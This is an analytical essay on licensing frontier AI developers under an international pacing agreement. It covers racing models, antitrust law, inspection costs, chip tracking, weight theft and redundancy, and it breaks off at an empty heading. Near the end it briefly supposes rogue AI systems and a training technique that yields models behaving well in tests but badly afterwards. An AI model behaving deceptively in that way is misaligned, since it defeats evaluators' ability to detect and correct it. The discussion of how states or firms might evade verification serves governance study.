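*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes several of these features. In its model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

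A disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Being further above the threshold never makes a disaster less likely. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because capabilities remain above the threshold until safety work catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Both firms start at the threshold and can either pace, which means advancing together at speed g, or race. Let λ, the effective danger of racing, be the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it has in the model.

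| Danger of racing | Stable outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but slowing down alone does not pay |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while constant racing is no longer stable | A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing |

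With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the safety threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety work helps because firms that pace give up less growth. But the middle region remains, so two firms could still race when both would prefer not to.

An agreement can help most in that middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival always races, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing immediately. If the rival would also slow down at the threshold, both could continue safely. The firms have the same interests in both cases and differ only in what they expect of each other. A treaty could change those expectations, but where λ is below the lower limit, it would also have to change the firms' payoffs.

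Firms find it harder to keep pacing when progress is hidden. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay L. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead if both then race. When λ is in the middle region and the rate of disaster can never exceed the upper limit, the firms can keep pacing only if L is short enough.

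The effect can be large. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 as before, with time measured in years, firms discounting future profit at a rate of 3, and the same danger at any distance above the threshold. If a year of racing carries a 45 per cent chance of disaster, pacing survives a delay of up to about one month. The limit rises to about three months at 53 per cent and about seven at 59 per cent. Below 39 per cent, even the shortest delay ends pacing, and above 63 per cent, pacing can survive any delay. These numbers depend on an extreme discount rate and very fast profit growth, so they are not forecasts for real laboratories. They illustrate how a secret project could ruin an agreement that both firms would keep if they could see each other's work.

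Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. Visibility makes pacing possible in more cases but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also stable in this version, no matter how long the delay is.

The model has only two firms, so it does not show what a third would do. One firm above the threshold endangers everyone, which suggests that each extra firm adds another way for pacing to fail. But a third competitor might also make pacing more attractive by reducing what each firm earns when all of them race. The cartel condition and the experiments give reasons to expect the first effect to be stronger, but nobody has yet shown this in a model with a safety threshold and hidden progress.

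### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, notes that "pacing" in the letter is vague enough to cover many policies, and proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Any agreement needs some definition of this kind, because licensees cannot punish a breach if they disagree about whether it happened.

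In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that AI, as it did more of the work of building its successors, could advance faster than efforts to control it. The first step would place independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the former Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported pacing. Dave Karpf (2026), who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

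A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. In the two-firm model, this step would help by making a breach visible sooner. The second step needs every leading company in the democracies to take part, and the third also needs their Chinese competitors.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this limit internally. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Neither the three steps in his first essay nor the five principles for legislation in the second limit the number of developers.

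These proposals are in tension with pacing in the two-firm model. Amodei wants companies to gain time for safety work without giving up America's lead, but in the model's pacing strategy the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may have to wait for it. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Even if the only licensees were one American and one Chinese organisation, the two would still have to agree whether to freeze the gap or let it close.

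### Competition law and what a treaty would change

Competition authorities limit market concentration partly because they believe collusion is easier among few firms. Having few licensees would therefore make a private agreement between them look more suspicious, even as it helped them keep a slowdown.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This can include an agreement to improve products more slowly, even one that never mentions price. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. European competition law also covers agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875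 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Neither case involved a technology that might cause a catastrophe, so a court could treat an AI slowdown differently.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in an American court for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages and an order against the conduct. Their evidence is almost entirely public. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to AP's *Lawsuit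 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both the exemption and more safety rules (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

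The plaintiffs stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to slow down. A treaty could change both facts, but it would bind states, so each state would have to put the limit into its own law or licence conditions. A licensee would then be obeying its government and would need no agreement with its rivals. If the treaty only encouraged licensees to negotiate a pace among themselves, they would remain exposed to similar lawsuits unless national law authorised the talks. A side agreement on prices or release dates would be open to challenge in either case.

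A mandate would also make the number of licensees less important, because governments could punish a breach. If δ is only 0.7 in the cartel condition, keeping the agreement is worth 1.67 to each of two firms, 0.67 to each of five and 0.33 to each of ten, while a breach earns 1, the whole market's profit in one period. Two firms therefore need no outside penalty, but five need an expected penalty of 0.33 and ten need 0.67. An expected penalty of 1 would be enough for any number of firms. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if inspectors would catch only one breach in four, the fine would have to be four times the expected penalty needed.

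## What each extra licensee adds to the work of verification

A fine deters breaches only if inspectors have a fair chance of finding them. Under a licensing regime, inspectors would check that licensees keep the conditions of their licences and look for anyone who trains a frontier model without one. Each extra licensee adds to the first job. The second is about as hard with three licences as with twenty, because it depends mainly on knowing where the world's AI chips are.

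*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For work that a licensee declares, inspectors have to confirm that its account is true and that the work was within the rules. For undeclared work, they have to rule out both secret data centres and secret training runs on chips they already know about. They would look for secret runs at the licensees' own sites, so that task also grows with the number of licensees. Only the search for secret data centres is largely independent of that number.

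A cheat will normally take the route least likely to be discovered, so a regime is only about as good as its weakest check. If, for example, inspectors would catch 80 per cent of violations at licensed sites but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, having fewer licensees to watch might let them raise the first figure to 95 per cent. That would help against a company that could not build a secret data centre, but a state that could build one would still have a 60 per cent chance of escaping discovery.

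### Inspecting one licensee

The licensee first declares its sites and the chips at each. Inspectors visit, compare the chips with the manufacturers' records, and install seals or cameras that would reveal tampering. On later visits they can check a random sample.

Verifiers also need equipment that monitors what the chips are doing. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips or in and out of the building, and sensors measure things like power use. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, and operators would probably have to introduce taps there in phases. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might require a separate sensor or tap for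 every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. These costs depend on the number of chips, so they would hardly change if the same chips were divided among twenty licensees instead of three.

Inspectors next check the records of training runs. The licensee commits to these records in advance, for example by handing over a digital fingerprint of them, so that it can't rewrite them later. Inspectors choose pieces at random, repeat the computation on secure machines with no outside connection, and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends this sampling because it keeps the extra work small. The secure machines could release as little as a yes or no answer, which would protect the licensee's secrets.

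The number of records inspectors must sample from a licensee depends on how much cheating they want to detect and hardly at all on the licensee's size. If a licensee has falsified 5 per cent of its records, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Inspectors therefore need to check 180 records for three licensees and 1,200 for twenty, even if the total amount of training is the same. A single sample of 60 from the combined records of all twenty would probably miss cheating by one of them. If one of twenty equal-sized licensees had falsified 5 per cent of its records, only 0.25 per cent of the combined records would be false, and the sample would have a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

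Inspectors can also interview staff and give them a safe way to report violations. These methods work better at large licensees. If each of 300 people who know about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody will. With 30 people the chance is 26 per cent. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink such teams. A violator could also let only a few carefully chosen people know.

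| Task | Cost paid once for the whole regime | Cost that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and chips | Building a chip registry | Visits and counts, for each site |
| Monitoring equipment | Designing it and testing it against attack | Making, installing and repairing it, mostly in proportion to chips |
| Training records | Developing the method and secure machines for repeating computations | Samples and reruns, for each licensee and its training runs |
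| Access to staff | Writing interview rules and setting up a reporting channel | Interviews and resident evaluators, for each licensee |
| Hidden data centres | Tracing the chips that already exist | Factory audits, satellite images and intelligence work, with little effect from the number of licensees |

Licensees that share a data centre save inspectors some visits but make it harder to assign blame. If a forbidden training run takes place there, the operator, one of its customers or the host government might be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators and governments to report violations, so that failing to report one would itself be evidence against them.

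### How large an inspectorate would have to be

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023, when the totals were similar, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site, according to NEI Magazine. That averages about 11 days per location.

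At the same rate, 30 AI data centres would need about 330 days of inspection a year, whether three or twenty licensees owned them. But inspectors might learn much less in 11 days at a data centre than at a nuclear plant, because a data centre can switch to a different task in minutes. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators inside developers. One version of this, with ten evaluators each spending 220 days a year inside each licensee, would add 6,600 days a year with three licensees and 44,000 with twenty, which is about three times the IAEA's worldwide total.

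An inspectorate of 200 full-time staff would still be a small expense beside the billions that frontier developers spend. Finding 200 people who understand frontier training and do not work for a frontier developer would probably be harder than paying them. An inspectorate for three licensees would need 30 staff.

### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a licensee that has done nothing wrong. For example, a repeated computation may not exactly match the original, because chips round numbers and the order of addition can change the result.

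If inspectors check each of n honest licensees once a month, and 1 per cent of checks produce a false alarm, they can expect 12 × 0.01 × n false alarms a year. That is about 0.4 with three licensees and 2.4 with twenty. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 70 per cent with three licensees and 9 per cent with twenty.

Most false alarms would end with an explanation, but some might not. If one in ten led to a dispute that destroyed the agreement, false alarms alone would end it after an average of 28 years with three licensees and about four years with twenty.

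Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real violations. To have no more false alarms with twenty licensees than with three, they would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent of checks to 0.15 per cent. If readings follow a bell curve and a violation shifts them by three standard deviations, the stricter standard lowers the chance that a single check catches the violation from 75 to 51 per cent.

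A second method of checking would be better if its errors were independent of the first method's. Suppose both methods have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and inspectors act only when they agree. With monthly checks, twenty licensees would together face one false alarm in about 42 years, and each check would still catch 56 per cent of violations. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that could be combined in this way: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In practice their errors would sometimes coincide, since an unusual but lawful training run might appear suspicious under several of them.

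When the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then investigating more closely, and then seeking more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the licensee turn off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Somebody has to decide when to take each step, and two rival governments may disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. A regime with twenty licensees would need such procedures within its first year.

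### Finding developers without a licence

*AI 2040: Plan A* imagines a joint American and Chinese regime that relies on controlling chips. As *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Both governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. They would find existing chips by looking for very large data centres and tracing sales records, then move them to "whitesites", data centres that each side can inspect and monitor. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

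None of these steps depends much on how many organisations hold licences. More legitimate buyers might make it slightly easier to divert chips, but inspectors would have to audit the same factories and trace the same old stock. Scher and colleagues would also use power records, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on large sites, because company publications are not reliable enough alone. Images may miss data centres that are underground or disguised.

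The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of computing power. A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began hiding chips a year before the deal. The 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, and the median is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of later detection. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1.5 million of them worked together at 40 per cent of full speed, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two days, though scattered chips would take longer.

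Even very good chip tracking therefore could not guarantee that nobody secretly trains a model above the usual threshold. Plan A uses tracking to keep secret projects far behind the licensed ones. It estimates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and it aims to finish the important safety work before then. It also expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train dangerous models on much smaller machines, at which point a regime based on finding chips would stop working.

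Past attempts to control chips give some reason for doubt. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Under a joint regime, the Chinese government would be expected to help stop this trade, so there should be less smuggling. But Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as using thousands of chips for several months, and even 10,000 smuggled chips would be enough for that.

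### How much of this is ready

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres and sorted them by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Later work has focused on how to build a verification system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections to locate chips could start immediately if inspectors had access to data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work against a determined state. They expect that cheats could evade the technical layers of verification until researchers solve a long list of problems.

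*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, inspectors could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort and purpose-built monitoring hardware. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this technology is one to two years away. The AI Futures Project also reports some progress on modifying existing chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Sites with such chips would need less inspection, so each licensee would add less verification work.

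In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He also disputes that the system would make trust unnecessary, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of chips, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. These objections apply equally to a regime with three licensees and one with twenty. A regime that began in 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, interviews and intelligence. Each extra site would add to the work of visits, and each extra licensee to the work of interviews.

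### Developers left outside

Issuing fewer licences shuts out more organisations that could train frontier models. These organisations have skilled staff and perhaps chips, and a secret project may be their only way to stay at the frontier. Inspectors also know less about them than about licensees.

Suppose that, among twelve capable organisations, each licensee has a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking the rules undetected and each excluded organisation has a 2 per cent chance. With three licences, the expected number of undetected violations is 0.21 a year (3 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.02). With ten licences, it is 0.14. If good chip tracking reduced the figure for excluded organisations to 0.5 per cent, the expected number would be 0.075 with three licences and 0.11 with ten. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example suggests that negotiators who want few licences should first make sure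 that excluded developers cannot get chips.

A company without a licence is still subject to its own country's police and courts, but an excluded state can refuse to join the regime. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI, and could sanction those that held out. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* calls this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI on its own.

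Friedman thinks this underestimates Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all have interests and bargaining power of their own. Plan A's chip controls depend on factories in Taiwan. A treaty that reserved every licence for American and Chinese organisations would need help from governments without a licensee. Those governments might ask for a licence, or for a place in a consortium that holds one, in return for letting auditors in.

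### Certifying states instead of firms

An international body could leave national governments to supervise firms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules and supervision met an agreed minimum. Civil aviation and shipping already have similar arrangements.

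Certified states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A state might even have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the task to others. Under this rule, violators would be punished unless governments agreed not to do so.

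The number of licensees would then be largely a national matter. A country could license one developer or ten without changing the number of certificates, so the international body's workload would depend mostly on the number of states. Each country would pay for inspections of the developers it licensed. Frontier developers might also prefer this, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter their laboratories. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor firms directly for states that lack the expertise.

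The weakness is that a government may go easy on its own companies, especially if it believes a rival government is doing the same. Wagman (2026) makes a similar point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* about evaluators inside companies, who can show what happens in a laboratory but do not tell Washington whether Beijing is complying. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible and that a pact should aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. For certification, this probably means that the international body would have to inspect some firms itself to test the national regulator, so each extra licensee would again add some work for that body.

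The threat of losing market access is also weaker against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because other countries could do without a small uncertified state's AI products much more easily than without theirs. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory training frontier models would fall outside it.

Any regime that relies on governments for access to firms can also lose access to all of a country's developers at once. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and had resumed them at only one site by June. According to the IAEA (2026), it had by then gone almost a year without access to the facilities attacked in June 2025 and no longer knew what had happened to the nuclear material it had been tracking there. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors could count the chips again,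 but they might never learn what the chips had been used to train.

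## Accidents, stolen models and the loss of a licensee

Even with good inspectors, a licensee can have an accident or have its model stolen. Each additional licensee is another organisation where this can happen, but it can also continue the work if another licensee has to stop.

### Adding up disasters and spares

Suppose each licensee has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. All n of them get through the year safely with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

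1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A second sum gives the chance that every licensee stops working in the same year. Part of that chance comes from common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables several licensees at once. Let c be the probability of a common cause that disables them all, and let q be each licensee's probability of failing for reasons of its own. The chance of losing all of them is then

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

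The table takes p as 2 per cent, c as 2 per cent and q as 8 per cent. Nobody knows the true values.

| Licensees | At least one causes a disaster | All stop working in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% |

Each additional licensee raises the chance of a disaster by nearly two percentage points. A second licensee sharply reduces the chance of losing them all, but further licensees barely change it, because they give no protection against a single cause that would remove every licensee at once.

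On these figures, a second licence cuts the chance of losing every licensee by 7.2 percentage points and adds 2.0 points of disaster risk. That is worthwhile if losing every licensee would be at least 27 per cent as bad as a disaster. A third licence cuts the chance of losing every licensee by only 0.6 points and adds 1.9 points of disaster risk, so it is worthwhile only if that loss would be more than three times as bad as a disaster. It is hard to believe the loss would be that bad if a disaster could kill large numbers of people and the loss means only that nobody trains new frontier models for a while.

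Both sums hold p, the risk per licensee, fixed, but p can change with n. It rises if rivalry leads developers to cut safety work, or if the same number of inspectors has to watch more sites. It may fall if licensees learn from each other's near misses, as airlines do from accident reports. p would have to fall to 0.6 per cent for ten licensees to be no more dangerous than three at 2 per cent each.

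The effect of adding licensees also depends on whether the danger comes from each organisation or from each training run. Suppose every large run has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending in disaster. One licensee that does ten runs a year then has an annual risk of about 2 per cent, and so do ten licensees that do one run each. The risk reaches about 18 per cent only if all ten licensees do ten runs each. A treaty that capped the total compute for frontier training would therefore limit the risk from training runs however many licences it allowed. It would do much less to reduce the risk from careless staff or poor security, which grows with the number of organisations.

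### When one optimist is enough

Some disasters would begin when a licensee goes ahead with a training run that it believes is safe but that the other licensees, looking at similar evidence, think is unsafe. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet cools anyway because one country thinks spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

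In their model, an initiative has a true value that may be negative. Each agent wants to go ahead only if the value is positive, but sees only an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the initiative for a good one. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is 29 per cent with two agents, 40 per cent with three, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

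In the model, the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually further from the truth than the most optimistic of two. This problem arises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Real licensees would also profit from going ahead, which would make the problem worse.

Agents can correct for this by acting only when their estimate of an initiative's value exceeds a cut-off above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cut-off when initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. It is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. With four agents, using the cut-off reduces the chance that somebody launches the harmful initiative in the example from 50 to 9 per cent, but the agents also pass up some good initiatives. Few boards would reason this way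 about their own product, so the paper also suggests a rule that gives the decision to one member or to an existing institution, which would remove the bias even if the member were chosen for being the tallest.

If a licence requires the regulator to approve each large training run, and the regulator's judgement is no better than a licensee's, it will wrongly approve the dangerous run 16 per cent of the time, whether there are two licensees or ten. This holds only if the regulator decides the question once. If four licensees each applied with their own tests and arguments, and the regulator considered each application afresh, the chance of it wrongly approving at least one would be 50 per cent.

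The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any member can block a decision. If four governments all had to agree before frontier training restarted after a halt, and each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block a safe restart half the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and points out that this was conceded in the 2016 version of the curse argument. Many valuable discoveries came from people whose colleagues thought they were wrong. But most of those people could fail without doing much damage, and their mistakes could be reversed. The objection is therefore a good reason to let many organisations work below the licensing threshold, but a weaker reason to let many decide separately whether to take a step that might be irreversible.

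### Theft of model weights

A thief needs only one copy of a frontier model's weights. If licensees are about equally advanced, the thief can steal from any of them. If each licensee has an independent 10 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 27 per cent with three licensees.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why this sum can mislead. The attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker might get in, grows partly with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems that may fail, and partly with their total size, because every employee is a possible spy and every building a possible way in. Three projects of 500 people have three sets of security systems and 1,500 people to vet between them. If a government merged them and then hired thousands more people to speed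 up the work, the merged project would have one set of systems but more people to vet, and could end up less secure.

The merged project could spend more on security and would probably get more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might start attacking it earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought does not know which effect is larger. If the extra attention raised the chance of theft from a single project to 20 per cent, three separate projects with a 7 per cent chance each would carry about the same overall risk of theft.

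The security of the worst-protected licensee matters more than the number of licensees. Suppose two licensees each have a 2 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and a third has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft that year is 23 per cent. Cancelling the third licence would reduce it to 4 per cent, but making the third licensee as secure as the other two would reduce it to 6 per cent. A strict security requirement would therefore bring most of the benefit of having fewer licensees, provided that every licensee can meet it.

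The number of developers that can meet a security standard depends on how strict it is. The highest standard in common use is Security Level 5, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines as protection that can withstand operations by the most capable states. It covers hacking, physical break-ins, disloyal staff and tampering in the supply chain. Level 4 should stop most of these states' routine operations, but not necessarily their top-priority ones. The task force is still working out how to reach Level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Several licensees can use the same secure hardware and software once engineers have designed them, but each licensee must pay to vet its own staff and guard its own buildings.

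Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's analysis with Tom Davidson, expects that the US government could bring two to five projects to Level 4 and perhaps to Level 5. This is one of the few estimates available, but it is an informal judgement with no calculation behind it, and Forethought says its authors are not security experts. The estimate also covers only American projects. Under a treaty with China, each country would have to protect its own licensees, partly against the other's spies, and would be unlikely to let the other inspect its defences in detail.

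The two countries would have less reason to steal from each other if both had licensees at the frontier. Forethought expects that a single, better-guarded Western project would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which can attack hard targets and would have a stronger motive to do so. Theft by a weaker group may be the greater worry for a licensing regime, because it would give a frontier model to a criminal gang or small state that could never train one, and inspectors would not know how it was being used.

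### A network of laboratories

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) makes the best-known argument that having several developers would improve safety. Yoshua Bengio expects that regulation will not stop every rogue AI, meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build defensive AI to fight such systems. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organisation would coordinate the work and set safety standards.

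He wants several laboratories so that there is no single point of failure. If one of them created a rogue AI, the others could counter it with systems at least as capable. If only one laboratory were at the frontier, or if one were far ahead, no other laboratory would have a system to match its rogue AI.

This works only if the laboratories share their progress. A laboratory that kept a major discovery to itself could move ahead of the others and become the single point of failure that the network is meant to prevent. Bengio thinks commercial developers would keep such discoveries to themselves, because their investors expect them to beat the competition. He also wants the laboratories to be independent of any one authority, since a government that controlled them all could cause them all to fail. An ordinary licensing regime with five competing companies meets neither condition.

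Adding laboratories also makes a rogue AI more likely to appear. Suppose p is again 2 per cent and, pessimistically, that nobody could stop a rogue AI from a lone laboratory. Two laboratories are then safer than one only if each could stop a rogue AI from the other at least half the time. With three laboratories, the defence has to succeed 66 per cent of the time, and with five, 79 per cent. Success rates this high seem plausible against some attacks. Against a computer worm, a defender with an equally capable AI could find and repair the flaws the attacker is looking for. But equal capability is not enough where attack is much easier than defence. Against an engineered virus, for example, making and distributing a vaccine takes months even if AI designs it in a day.

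Sharing valuable research gives thieves more places to steal it from, which is why Bengio would keep the defensive work secret from everyone outside the network. Laboratories that share methods will also tend to share flaws. If all five laboratories use a training technique that produces an AI that behaves well in tests but badly afterwards, there may be no good AI left to defend against the bad ones.

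### Spares in spaceflight and nuclear weapons

In 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing got the larger contract, worth up to $4.2 billion against SpaceX's $2.6 billion. SpaceX first flew a crew in 2020, but Boeing's Starliner capsule did not do so until June 2024. On the way to the station, Starliner leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed. NASA decided not to bring the two astronauts back in it, and the capsule landed empty in September. The crew came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after nine months in space instead of the planned week or so.

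Having SpaceX as a second contractor allowed NASA to refuse a risky flight on Starliner, which would have been much harder with no other American capsule. A regulator with only one licensee would have a similar problem, since suspending it would mean stopping all frontier development. SpaceX could help only because it already had a working capsule and regular flights rather than just a design. Even so, American regulators grounded its Falcon 9 rocket for about two weeks in July 2024 after an unrelated failure, while engineers were still testing Starliner's thrusters.

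The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear warheads. It founded Livermore in 1952, nine years after Los Alamos, largely because the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Livermore's first two test devices failed badly, but it went on to design the warhead for the first submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Since the country stopped explosive testing in 1992, each laboratory has also reviewed the other's work. When nobody can test a weapon, it helps to have a second group of experts who can check the calculations and have no stake in defending them. Regulators of frontier AI might want a second group of experts for the same reason, since they can't let a catastrophe happen to find out whether a model would cause one.

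Los Alamos and Livermore are less separate than they look. The University of California ran both for half a century. In July 2004, Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work after staff could not find two classified computer disks and a laser injured an intern's eye. The energy secretary then ordered every site in his department that used such disks, including Livermore, to stop using them while it checked its procedures. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed. A mistake at one laboratory interrupted work at both because they had the same regulator, and an AI regulator might well respond to one licensee's mistake by interrupting work at the others.

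### OpenAI's pause

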